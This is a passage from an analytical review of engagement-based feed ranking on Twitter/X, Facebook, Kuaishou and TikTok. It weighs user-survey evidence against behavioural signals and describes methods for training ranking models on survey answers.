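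Milli and her co-authors encountered this problem in three days of Twitter notification data. They initially gave every notification a 50% chance of being valued. When their model ignored the link between clicking and the button, a click lowered that chance to 32%, and most other actions that should have raised it also lowered it. When the model included the link, a click raised the chance to 65% and a reply raised it to 93%. The model also captured differences that a weighted sum of separate actions would miss. A long stay in the app was strong evidence of value if the user had opened the notification from their phone's home screen (91%), but not if they were already in the app and clicked it there (64%).

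The evidence that these figures measure value is weak. The researchers describe five kinds of evidence that such a measure needs, including agreement with what people say in surveys and good results when a service uses it. They tested only one, whether the estimates fit together as expected. They had also revised the model after an earlier version produced unreasonable results, so it is not surprising that the final results look reasonable.

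To fit the model, Milli and colleagues also assumed that users valued none of the notifications Twitter had sent at random and half of those its algorithm had chosen. They acknowledge that if the algorithm had simply become good at attracting clicks, the method could mistake those clicks for value. The anchor also misses anyone who keeps watching alarming health videos without pressing the button, so such a model would probably rate those videos as valuable to them.

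### What happens at the top of the ranking

An imperfect measure can work well until a system starts to maximise it. Suppose a service has 1,000 posts. For 990 of them, the engagement score equals the benefit to the reader, and the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 10. The other ten are bait, each with a score of 15 and a benefit of −5. Across all 1,000 posts, the correlation between engagement and benefit is 0.79, which most researchers would consider high.

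| Posts shown | Average benefit |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 4.9 |
| The 500 with the highest scores | 7.3 |
| The 10 with the highest scores | −5 |

Selecting content by engagement helps users when the selection is mild and harms them when it is strong. Feeds select very strongly. The feed in the RecFlow data picks six videos from about 100 million to send to a phone, so engagement bait could fill the screen even if it made up a very small share of the videos. Creators also notice what spreads and make more of it.

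*Ranking by engagement* (2023) argues that real platforms have this problem. It says the posts with the highest predicted engagement are very often clickbait, spam or scams, because engagement measures immediate appeal and the most appealing items are often the most disappointing. *How Could Facebook Align its ML Systems to Human Values?* (2022) gives examples from Twitter and YouTube. Optimising for likes and replies brought toxic tweets to the top of Twitter's feed. YouTube had moved from clicks to watch time partly to avoid misleading thumbnails, but optimising for watch time led to needlessly long videos. These examples are anecdotes, but *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter, also found that ranking by engagement amplified posts that users said made them feel worse.

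More accurate prediction won't necessarily serve users better. Lerman argues that quick emotional reactions are easier to predict than considered judgements because they are more frequent and vary less from person to person. If a network can predict which posts will make people angry but not which ones they will still be glad they saw a week later, its predictions of anger will vary widely between posts, while its predictions of lasting satisfaction will all be close to the average. Even a value formula that weighted both predictions equally would then rank posts largely by anger. Lerman offers this as a theoretical framework and does not test it on new data.

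### When recommendations change tastes

The models so far treat people's tastes as fixed, but a feed can change them. In *Why Spotify Might Work Better If It Were Worse at Its Job*, Samsun Knight explains a model from a 2026 paper in the *Journal of Cultural Economics*, "Engagement-based curation and the evolution of taste". In this model, people enjoy a style of music more as they get used to it, then eventually tire of it.

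Suppose, for illustration, that someone's enjoyment of a style after n recent plays is

2 + 1.2n − 0.06n²

Engagement starts at 2, peaks at 8 after 10 plays and is back to 2 after 20. It is about 5.1 after both 3 plays and 17 plays, but one more play raises it to 5.8 in the first case and lowers it to 4.2 in the second. A service that treats engagement as a sign of fixed quality can't distinguish the two cases.

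Knight describes two ways a service can go wrong, one of which is impatience. A/B tests generally run for weeks or months, while a taste for a new genre can take years to develop. Knight imagines a modern algorithm testing early hip-hop on disco and funk listeners in 1978. Few would have engaged with it at first, so the algorithm would have accurately predicted that those listeners would not engage, and dropped it.

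A music service can also fail to recognise that its own recommendations have shaped the tastes it measures. If it plays a style until listeners are sick of it, it can learn to predict their boredom perfectly without ever discovering that a rest would have revived their interest. Economists call this a self-confirming equilibrium, because the service's beliefs are correct as long as it keeps behaving the same way. Showing items at random can fill other gaps in a log, but a few random plays would not be enough here, because listeners need to hear an unfamiliar style many times before their response changes.

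In the model, moderately inaccurate recommendations can make listeners better off in the long run, because the mistakes give them a break from familiar styles and let them come to like unfamiliar ones. Too many mistakes are harmful, and a service could get the same benefit by deliberately exploring more. The result is theoretical, and the size of the benefit in practice would depend on how quickly people tire of things. Algorithms are also only one influence on taste. *The Shrinking Sweet Spot* (Lokwani Di Matteo and Sacco, 2026) argues that existing models fail to explain how algorithms interact with social influence and institutional gatekeepers.

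Changing tastes also make it harder to say what it means to serve someone well. In the bedtime campaign, the platform boosted celebrity videos and people kept using the app more for weeks. If the boost uncovered an interest they already had, the old feed was underserving them. If it created the interest, they might, on reflection, have judged its value differently before and after the campaign, and the two-selves model has no rule for choosing between those judgments.

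### Do return visits solve the problem?

Many companies would say they care about whether people come back, not about any single session. *Ranking by engagement* argues that platforms value engagement only as a means to an end and would choose retention if the two conflicted. The two-selves model partly supports this focus on retention. In that model, the forward-looking self decides whether to open the app, so visits contain information about its preferences that session length does not.

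Suppose two users both have v = 2 and q = 0.8. The first has W = 1, as before, while the second has better alternatives, so W = 1.5.

| p | Videos per visit | Users who visit | Total videos | First user's utility | Second user's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 4 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 7.3 | 1 | 7.3 | 2.7 | 0 (stays away) |

At p = 0.7, a company that looked only at the average visit would see it rise by almost half. Counting users would show that one of the two had left. But at p = 0.5, both users still come and watch more than at p = 0, so every measure in the company's log is the same or better, even though both users are worse off.

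Return visits show that a service is better than the alternative, but it may be worse than it could be. People's alternatives vary from day to day, so if the service got worse, they would probably skip a few more evenings before quitting altogether. Frequency of use is therefore a more sensitive measure than the number of people who leave, but it depends on people foreseeing how a visit will go. Someone who expects to watch five videos and watches 14 may still come back every night.

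Optimising for retention can also favour some content that people might not endorse. *Ranking by engagement* adds that sensitive content is often both engaging and good at bringing people back, so switching the target from engagement to retention would not remove it. If tastes take years to develop, a retention test that lasts a few weeks will miss that development, just as a test of clicks would. Knight thinks Spotify's algorithm has become more conservative by favouring familiarity and retention over discovery.

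How much people will put up with before leaving depends on what else they could be doing. In the model, the user with a W of 1.5 leaves once p passes 0.63, while someone with a W of 0.5 stays until p reaches about 0.94. At that point, an average session is 20 videos long and 15 of them are unwanted. The most loyal users of a very moreish feed may be those with the worst alternatives.

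## What do studies find when they ask users?

Longer viewing could mean that a feed is better or worse, and asking users is the obvious way to find out which. Some researchers have shown people posts from their own feeds and asked whether they wanted to see those posts. Others have changed people's feeds at random and surveyed the users weeks later. Much of this research concerns Twitter, now X, where a browser extension lets researchers collect and alter feeds without the company's help.

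### Twitter's ranking, judged tweet by tweet

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 people in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week for an audit published in 2025. In February 2023, a browser extension collected the top ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking chose for each person, and covered the page so that participants could not read them in advance. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. This chronological timeline reflects people's choices about whom to follow, but not Twitter's predictions of what they will respond to.

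Participants then went through all of these tweets, about 20 each, in random order. They reported how each tweet made them feel, which emotions its author seemed to express and whether it was political. For political tweets, they also judged whether the author was hostile to the opposing side. For every tweet, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them others like it (yes, no or indifferent).

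| Outcome | Ranked timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Wanting to see such tweets, all tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Hostility to the author's political opponents | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's view of the opposing side afterwards | −0.17 SD |

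SD (standard deviation) measures how much answers typically vary. If the answers followed bell curves, a difference of 0.06 SD would mean that a random tweet from the ranked timeline scored higher than a random chronological one 52% of the time. The figure is 45% for −0.18 SD and 63% for 0.47 SD. The differences in what people wanted to see are therefore small in both directions, while the difference in anger is larger.

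Users slightly preferred Twitter's selection to the chronological one, which counts against the idea that ranking by engagement simply gives people things they don't want. But they liked its political tweets less than the ones they would have seen without ranking. These results are compatible if the ranking did better with other subjects. Suppose yes counts as 1, no as −1, and all chronological tweets average 0.30. If ranking lowers the average for political tweets to 0.15 and raises it for the rest to 0.40, and 30% of tweets are political, the overall average rises to 0.325. A company that checked only the overall average would see a small improvement and miss the decline for political tweets.

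Twitter's own A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the service with the ranked timeline than with the chronological one. Time spent therefore weakly matches stated preference for the timeline as a whole, but not for its political tweets. The A/B tests measured time on the whole service, so they do not show that the unwanted political tweets kept people there.

Readers of the ranked timeline reported feeling happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious. Milli and her co-authors had expected happiness to rise and the other three emotions to fall, since companies test their rankings for whether users come back. Anger stood out in political tweets, whose authors expressed 0.75 SD more of it and whose readers felt 0.37 SD more.

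The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and the audit captured their timelines at a single point in time. The ranking also influences the chronological baseline, because people often follow accounts that the ranking has shown them. This probably makes the two timelines more alike. However, the language model GPT-4 rated the tweets' emotions, partisanship and hostility much as the participants did, so those results do not depend only on readers' own political views.

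### Stated values and replies on X

Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked people about their values in life rather than about particular posts. In September and October 2024, they recruited 715 American X users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They used a standard psychological scheme of 19 values, including caring, tradition, the security of society and the preservation of nature. A language model trained on human judgements rated how strongly each post expressed each value.

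A browser extension collected posts from each person's "Following" and "For You" feeds. The analysis covered only posts by accounts the person followed, and estimated which values made such a post more likely to appear in "For You". The researchers call this amplification. They then ranked the 19 values by how much the person cared about them and by how strongly the feed amplified them, and compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation:

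ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is 19 and d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

| Compared with people's stated values | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | about the same | about the same |
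| What the feed amplifies | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| What the feed amplifies, repeat study | | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| What people think the feed amplifies | | 0.031 | 0.162 |
| Posts they liked | | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Posts they reposted | | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Posts they replied to | | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that matched their values, but the feed tended to pick the posts from those accounts that matched less well. It favoured posts about tradition, following rules and keeping society safe over posts about caring for others and protecting nature. The mismatch is real but mild. A correlation of −0.15 means that the feed's ordering of values differs from the person's on roughly 55 in every 100 pairs, compared with 50 by chance. The figure is about 58 for Democrats and about 51 for Republicans, whose feeds matched their values very slightly in the repeat study.

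Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies explain the mismatch. People liked and reposted posts that fit their values, but their replies had little relation to their values, and Democrats replied slightly more to posts that conflicted with theirs. X's formula gives a predicted reply much more weight than a predicted like. Someone who argues with objectionable posts could therefore be shown more of them and reply again, which would train the network to predict more replies.

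The evidence for this loop is thin. The data on individual behaviour contain 961 actions by 149 people, and only 6.8% of actions were replies. If that share applies to these 961 actions, the comparison between the parties rests on about 65 replies. The researchers say the explanation still needs a causal test. Part of the pattern could also have a simpler cause. A feed that promoted tradition over caring for every user would clash with the values of anyone who puts caring first, even if it learned nothing from that person's replies.

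The study also assumes that a post suits people who hold the value it expresses, but someone who cares deeply about nature may still open X to read about football. Milli's team asked people more directly whether they wanted to see the posts, so its finding about political tweets is better evidence of dissatisfaction.

Some accounts of the study make claims that its data do not support. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the study found the opposite for likes and reposts, which make up most engagement. The article also says that a feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour, but the study did not compare better and worse algorithms or follow feeds over time. Epstein's team measured values, not anger, yet Stanford University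 republished the article's text as *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage*, and 404 Media titled its report *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026).

The researchers made stronger claims outside the journal. In an article reprinted by Stuff, three of them call the heavy weight on replies "the smoking gun", whereas their paper says only that such a loop is possible. They also write that the amplified content is more than four times more misaligned for Democrats than for Republicans. Such a ratio means little when one of the numbers is close to zero, and the repeat study would give no sensible ratio because its Republican figure was positive.

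### News that people open and news they say they want

People's clicks and answers also differ on subjects other than politics. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied news quality with Americans aged 18 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts and react as they normally would. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each type they wanted in an ideal feed. Half the posts were high quality, such as fact-checks and reports from trustworthy outlets. The rest came from untrustworthy, conspiracy or extremely partisan sources.

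The participants gave significantly more coins to the high-quality posts but did not engage with them significantly more often. One person recalled liking a conspiracy post once and then being shown many similar ones.

The study describes how some people experience the gap, but doesn't measure how common it is. Kim and colleagues deliberately excluded the four people who showed no gap and analysed the remaining 20 who completed the interviews, so everyone in the final group had engaged with a type of low-quality post they had given at most one coin. That criterion is easy to meet, because ten coins spread across eight posts average only 1.25 each. The countdown clock and the instruction to act instinctively probably also encouraged hastier reactions than the coin task did.

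A much larger experiment tested the effect of recommending what people say they would ideally want. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first asked 898 people how much they "actually" wanted to read each of 52 news articles, and how much they would "ideally" want to. They trained one set of models on the "actual" answers and another on the "ideal" answers. A further 6,488 people reacted to 42 of the articles. Most then received a recommendation from one of the two sets, chosen at random, while a control group got a random article. The two sets often recommended the same article, so the main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom they would have recommended different ones. The figures in the table are ratings out of 7, except in the first row.

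| | Recommended by "actual" preference | Recommended by "ideal" preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off for reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |

A company would choose the "actual" recommender if it counted clicks or surveyed users about enjoyment, but the "ideal" one if it asked whether people felt better off. Personal finance tips were more common among the "ideal" recommendations, and a celebrity paternity scandal was more common among the "actual" ones. Unsurprisingly, people enjoyed the scandal more and thought the finance tips did them more good.

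Both recommenders did better than random articles on every measure, including whether people felt better off. Predicting what people are drawn to therefore worked much better than not personalising at all.

Each person received only one recommendation and chose between that article and a random one, rather than between reading it and closing the app. The researchers then had everyone read the recommended article, including those who had not chosen it. Both recommenders were trained on survey answers, so the "actual" one only approximates a model trained on a log. People said they would pay about 19% more for the "ideal" service and would be more likely to use it again, but nobody had to pay, and the researchers did not observe whether anyone came back.

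### Changing the feed for weeks or months

Longer experiments can show whether a ranking affects how much people use a service and how they feel in general. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to chronological feeds during the 2020 US election. These users spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active. This confirms that the platforms' usual rankings raised engagement, but people may have used the chronological feeds less either because they found them worse or because they found them easier to stop using.

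Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested switching between the ranked and chronological feeds in both directions. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 X users to stay on one feed or the other for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised a combined measure of engagement by 0.14 SD. About 82% of those who switched used X at least as much as before, compared with 77% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among people who had been using the ranked feed, switching to the chronological one lowered engagement by 0.06 SD, which could be due to chance.

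Neither switching to the ranked feed nor switching away from it had a significant effect on well-being. Among people who switched to the ranked feed, well-being worsened by an estimated 0.033 SD, with a margin of error ranging from a slight improvement to a worsening of about 0.1 SD. A large average effect over seven weeks is therefore unlikely, but there could be a small one, or larger effects on some people that cancel out in the average. Users had also chosen their original feeds, so those who switched to the ranked feed may differ from those who switched away from it.

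A chronological feed is only one alternative. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five others on Facebook, Reddit and X from September 2024 to February 2025. A browser extension changed the feeds of the 9,386 participants, except those in a control group. Two versions moved constructive posts up, and one of these also moved toxic posts down. Of the other three, one replaced some political posts with ones that both parties might value, one showed posts that contradict stereotypes about Democrats and Republicans, and one added reliable news.

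On average, the new rankings reduced time on Facebook by 0.37 minutes a day and on Reddit by 0.20 minutes, but raised it on X by 0.32 minutes. The result for X shows that a company's own ranking does not necessarily produce the most use. That result covers only desktop computers, though, and most social media use is on phones.

People reported a slightly worse experience, by 0.038 SD on an index of four questions about the previous two weeks. Most of the decline came from the versions that added news (−0.068 SD) or challenged stereotypes (−0.064 SD). The version that moved constructive posts up and toxic ones down had no significant effect on the index. Stray and colleagues suggest that news can be depressing, that people can dislike having their preconceptions challenged, and that the added posts may have displaced ones from accounts people had chosen to follow. Replacing an engagement-based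 ranking with one designed to be good for society can thus leave users less satisfied, though the experiment found no effect on well-being.

Removing hostile posts may reduce engagement slightly. *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, from The Decoder, describes another experiment on X, in which people with less hostile feeds spent slightly less time there and gave fewer likes. More exposure to hostile political posts was associated with more anger and sadness. Milli's team, however, citing an earlier account of the same research, says that liking and sharing did not fall, so any loss was probably small.

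In terms of the two-selves model, experiments in which people give up a platform compare the whole service with the user's alternatives, whereas experiments that switch feeds compare two versions of the service. Leaving removes friends' posts, groups and advertisements as well as the ranking, and frees time for something else. Gauthier and colleagues cite two such experiments on leaving Facebook, from 2018 and 2020, for their political effects. If people felt better after leaving Facebook, this would not show that a different ranking would have helped those who stayed.

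### Why survey answers can mislead

Survey respondents may give answers that they think the researcher wants to hear, or that make them look better than they are. Suppose users want 60% of the political tweets in both the ranked and the chronological timeline, whether the tweets are angry or not, but say they don't want a third of the angry ones they do want. If 50% of the ranked tweets and 30% of the chronological ones are angry, users will say they want 50% of the ranked tweets and 54% of the chronological ones. The survey would then show a preference for the chronological timeline that does not exist. The ranking in the Twitter audit did select angrier political tweets, so such misreporting could explain part of the −0.18 SD.

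Kim's team asked interview participants to design a feed for a fictional person, such as an 18-year-old with no fixed political views. This makes it easier for participants to be honest about the kinds of posts people enjoy, but their answers are then about what someone else should see.

Careless answers are less of a threat to the audit's main comparison. The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, but answering several questions about each of 20 tweets is tiring, and some of the rest probably stopped thinking about their answers. Because the two timelines' tweets were mixed together, tiredness should affect both about equally. Carelessness of this kind hides differences more often than it creates them. If a quarter of the answers were random, for example, a true difference of 8 percentage points would shrink to 6.

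Hypothetical questions are harder to correct for. Participants in Kim's study gave up nothing by spending their coins, and people who ask for more serious news in an ideal feed don't have to read it after a long day at work. A stated value is even further from a decision about a particular post. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), people chose the values used to rank their feeds. They recognised the resulting feed 72.6% of the time when they had chosen one value, but 61.5% when they had chosen several. Values and posts are connected, but people often can't see the connection even in feeds built from their own choices.

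Long studies also lose participants. Stray's team received 16,823 responses to its first survey and 3,739 to its last. The team found no sign that those who dropped out differed from those who stayed, but it could check only the characteristics it had measured.

Ranking by users' sincere answers can also have unwelcome results. For each person, Milli and her co-authors simulated a timeline of the ten tweets that person most wanted to see, out of about 20 they had rated. These timelines contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's ranking. However, almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in Twitter's ranking.

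Suppose someone's 20 tweets include two attacks on their own party and two on the opposing one, and of these four they want to see only the attacks on the opposing party. Ranking by their survey answers halves the number of hostile tweets, but the two that remain confirm what they already think. The answers may accurately measure what this person wants, but a feed that satisfies its user can still be bad for political debate, which the survey doesn't measure.

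A partial solution may be to break ties between equally wanted tweets by putting the less hostile ones first. When the researchers did this in the same simulation, hostility fell sharply without any increase in content from the reader's own side. The choice of tweets may also have exaggerated the problem. About half came from a ranking that favours engagement, so people may have had few polite tweets from the other side to choose from.

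In Kim's study, the feeds that participants designed for a fictional person were about as politically mixed as one ranked by total engagement. This may partly be because the researchers supplied posts from across the political spectrum and many participants were independents. But people who build a whole feed may also include opposing views for balance, even if they would say "no" when asked about any one of those posts. Platforms that train on ratings of single posts can't capture this wish for variety.

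### How far the findings extend

The evidence that engagement-based ranking departs from what users say they want is strongest for political posts on Twitter, where Milli's team asked people about the posts themselves. Epstein's team also found a mismatch on X, but they compared the ranking with people's general values, using posts on all subjects from accounts they followed. For Twitter as a whole, Milli's audit found that users slightly preferred the ranked timeline. The experiments on Facebook, Instagram and Reddit show that changing the ranking affects how much people use these services, but give much less evidence about which posts people want. None of these studies measured satisfaction with a short-video feed, a music service or a shop. Someone looking for running shoes may have little reason to say that their clicks misrepresent what they want, so the results for political tweets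 may not apply to shopping.

The results also depend on which outcome is measured. The Twitter audit found clear differences in the emotions that posts express and smaller differences in whether people want those posts. Facebook and Instagram users spent substantially less time on the platforms when the ranking was turned off, but the later experiments found only small changes in use. People can also be annoyed by several posts a day without becoming measurably less happy with life. Stray's team found that reported experience became slightly worse, but neither that experiment nor the one by Gauthier and colleagues found a significant effect on well-being.

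Comparing a feed with a chronological one also does not show how good a feed could be. Newest-first order has faults too. Guess and colleagues found that it increased the untrustworthy content people saw on Facebook and Instagram. An audit of one platform at one time also does not measure how ranking affects what people write. If people write angrier tweets because these spread further, those tweets appear in the chronological feed too, and their anger becomes part of the baseline.

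Platforms also change faster than researchers can publish. Epstein's team collected the feeds for its study in autumn 2024 and published the results in August 2026. Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded that X no longer favoured replies in the same way. According to 404 Media, Bier said that the reply prediction had been the largest cause of ragebait, and that a "15x boost" for replies to friends' posts, introduced the month before, had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. Bier's account supports the idea that angry replies were steering the feed, but he gave no data on the improvement, and nobody has yet repeated the study on the new feed.

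## Can a ranking model learn from better evidence of preference?

Outside researchers can survey X's users, but they can't change how X trains its model. A platform can put questions in its own feed every day and train on the answers. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop of academics and platform staff, where five of the seven platforms represented said they already used surveys about individual items.

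Survey answers are too scarce to train a large network on their own, so platforms train it on billions of logged actions and use the answers to adjust its output.

### Meta's interest survey

Meta asks users in randomly chosen Facebook Reels sessions how well a video they have just seen matches their interests, on a scale from 1 to 5. It collects thousands of answers a day, and in January 2026 it explained how it trains on them. Engineers reduce each answer to yes or no. A small model then learns to predict that yes or no from the probabilities the main ranking model has already calculated, along with some extra information about the user and the video.

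This design needs few answers because the main model has already learned who tends to like what. For example, the main model may predict that someone is equally likely to finish two videos but much more likely to share one of them. A few thousand answers could be enough to learn whether people rate the more shareable kind of video higher. But two videos with the same predictions and the same extra information must get the same score, even if users would rate them very differently.

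Meta compared the small model with a hand-written rule for guessing which videos match a user's interests.

| Measure | Rule | Survey-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy: share of all videos classified correctly | 59.5% | 71.5% |
| Precision: share of predicted matches that users confirmed | 48.3% | 63.2% |
| Recall: share of actual matches that it identified | 45.4% | 66.1% |

Together these figures imply that about 39% of the answers counted as a match. Labelling every video a poor match would therefore have been right about 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rule. The model clearly learned something, but the rule was a weak baseline. It was also not the ranking that Reels used before, so the table doesn't show how often engagement-based ranking picks videos that match people's interests.

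Meta now includes the small model's score in the value formula for Reels, where a high score gives a video a modest boost and a low score moves it down. It also uses the scores at an earlier stage, when it selects candidate videos. In an A/B test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

Meta apparently did not have to give up engagement to get better ratings, as a company might have expected. But engagement can rise because a feed is better or because it is harder to stop using, so the 5.2% increase is weak evidence that users benefited. The ratings are better evidence, but someone waiting for medical test results could truthfully give a video about symptoms five out of five for matching their interests and still wish they had not watched it.

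### Kuaishou's separate pathway

Li and colleagues train Kuaishou's ranking network itself on survey answers, using a method called EASQ. Kuaishou asks users whether they are satisfied with a video, and they can answer "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Only about one view in 10,000 yields an answer. If the network used all the same parameters to learn from these answers as from likes and watch times, training on the far more numerous behavioural records would soon overwrite what it had learned from the answers.

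EASQ therefore gives the answers some adjustable values of their own. Let x be the input to a layer of the main network and W its weights, so that the layer's output is Wx. Next to W, Li and colleagues put two thin matrices, A and B, which add a correction:

output = Wx + BAx

If W had 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it would contain a million values. With 8 rows in A and 8 columns in B, the correction would need only 16,000, a more realistic number to learn from scarce data. This technique is called low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, and is common in training language models.

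Above this layer the network splits into a behaviour branch and a satisfaction branch. Both receive the full sum, but errors in predicting behaviour change only W, and errors in predicting satisfaction change only A and B. The behaviour branch can therefore use what the network has learned from the answers without overwriting it.

A further loss pushes the behaviour branch, which produces the final ranking, towards the survey answers. It takes a video that got the answer "satisfied" and one that got "dissatisfied". Let y⁺ and y⁻ be the behaviour branch's scores for the two videos, and s⁺ and s⁻ the satisfaction branch's scores. The loss is

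L = −ln σ(β [ln(y⁺/y⁻) − ln(s⁺/s⁻)])

with β = 0.1. It falls as the behaviour branch favours the satisfying video more strongly, compared with how strongly the satisfaction branch favours it. Li and colleagues adapted it from direct preference optimisation, a way of training language models on people's choices between two replies. That method normally compares the model with a frozen copy. EASQ uses the satisfaction branch instead, which keeps learning from new answers.

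Comparing the two branches matters less than the formula suggests. The loss pushes on ln(y⁺/y⁻) with strength β(1 − σ(…)), where the dots stand for the expression inside the loss. This strength is 0.050 when the two branches favour the satisfying video equally, and only 0.056 when the satisfaction branch's ratio is ten times the behaviour branch's. So the loss mostly raises videos that users said they liked above ones they said they didn't, with nearly the same force each time. In tests that removed one part of the system at a time, removing the low-rank correction hurt performance most.

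They tested EASQ for seven days in two parts of the app, on about 5% of the traffic.

| Measure | First part of the app | Second part |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-day retention | +0.042% | +0.043% |
| Watch time | +0.563% | +0.456% |
| Likes | +0.497% | +0.243% |
| Forwards | +2.177% | +2.052% |
| "Satisfied" answers | +0.929% | +0.531% |
| "Dissatisfied" answers | −0.652% | −1.129% |

Every measure improved in both places, which is unlikely to be luck, although the paper gives no margins of error. Li and colleagues also compared people's answers with their behaviour. People who said they were satisfied with a video had engaged with it more than they usually did, for example by liking or watching it, and dissatisfied people had engaged less. Most people, then, probably weren't tapping at random. But this agreement can't show that answers are better evidence than behaviour, because that would require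 cases where the two disagree and the answers turn out to be right.

### Who answers, when and to what question

Survey labels also have selection problems. Suppose a service sends 10,000 questionnaires to keen users and 10,000 to reluctant ones. Of the keen users, 4% answer and 80% of those are satisfied. Of the reluctant ones, 1% answer and 50% of those are satisfied. The service receives 500 answers, of which 370 are positive, so satisfaction appears to be 74%. If the people who answered are typical of their groups, the true figure is 65%.

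Nonresponse weighting corrects this the way propensity weighting corrects for position, by counting each answer as 1 divided by the probability of getting it. The 320 satisfied keen users count as 320/0.04 = 8,000 people, and the 50 satisfied reluctant users count as 50/0.01 = 5,000. The weighted total is 13,000 satisfied people out of the 20,000 asked, or 65%.

Yu, Li and colleagues (2024) describe such a system at TikTok in *USM*. One model predicts whether someone will answer a survey, largely from how often they have answered before. The system uses these predictions to weight the survey answers when training a second model. In the quarter of cases where an answer was least likely, the weighting raised the AUC for the satisfaction survey from 0.71 to 0.855.

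But the researchers could test the model only on the answers they received. Weighting assumes that reluctant users who answer are like reluctant users who don't, which can easily be false. If half of a reluctant group is satisfied, and satisfied people answer 0.5% of the time while dissatisfied people answer 1.5% of the time, the group's average response rate is 1%, so each answer is weighted by 100. But only a quarter of the answers will be positive, so the weighted estimate of satisfaction in this group will be 25% instead of 50%. Weighting also magnifies careless answers, since one accidental tap by a reluctant user counts as 100 people. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that some users may answer at random and leave the problem to later work.

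When the question appears also affects the answers. EASQ shows its questionnaire only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the middle of the video, so that answers are based on some real viewing. Suppose 1,000 people see a video with a misleading opening. 600 of them are annoyed and swipe away within five seconds, while 300 of the 400 who stay are satisfied. The survey would measure satisfaction at 75%, when the true figure is 30%. No weighting can fix this, because the 600 had no chance of being asked. The log still records how quickly they left, so the ranking model has other evidence about them.

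*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes surveys on a large social media platform that also appear after videos people skipped. This includes annoyed viewers, but it also collects some opinions on videos that people barely saw. All these surveys ask about a video moments after it was on screen, so they can't detect later regret, such as when someone enjoys an alarming video at 11 p.m. and regrets it at 2 a.m.

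The wording of survey questions also affects the answers. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it would anger others. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Most videos, for example, are good enough for people to call them "worth your time". YouTube responded with a scale that ran from "not good" through "good" and "very good" to "absolutely outstanding".

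Even with enough answers, predicting them is hard. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with people's actual answers, so they accounted for about 4% of the variation.

### Do better survey scores bring people back?

Several platforms at the workshop reported that at least one of their survey models was associated with higher long-term retention, although others were not. Cunningham and colleagues concluded that surveys can help retention, but said they knew of no clear public evidence for this.

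Meta's January 2026 report states that every use of the interest model improved retention, but it gives no figures, so the gains could have been large or barely detectable. Other companies have published figures.

| Source | What changed | Effect on retention |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Ranking uses predicted answers about interest | An improvement of unstated size |
| Yu and colleagues | A better-designed network for predicting survey answers | +0.01% in the long term |
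| Li and colleagues | EASQ | +0.042% and +0.043% over seven days |
| Bakhshi and colleagues | Ranking uses predicted answers about returning | +0.030% sessions per user over 14 days |

Each company measures retention differently, so the rows are not directly comparable. The TikTok figure comes from a change to the network's design, not from the nonresponse weighting. Only Bakhshi and colleagues give a margin of error (±0.026). Their result is about three extra sessions for every 10,000, though the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to nearly six. There is now some public evidence that surveys can raise retention, but the published effects are tiny.

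Bakhshi and colleagues chose their question with retention in mind, asking people how likely they were to return to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. They compared this question with two others and tested whether the answers helped predict who would come back the next day. Each question had about 60,000 to 76,000 answers from 18 countries.

| Information used | Accuracy in predicting next-day return |
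|---|---|
| Behaviour and background only | 78.0% |
| Plus "was this video worth your time?" | 78.0% |
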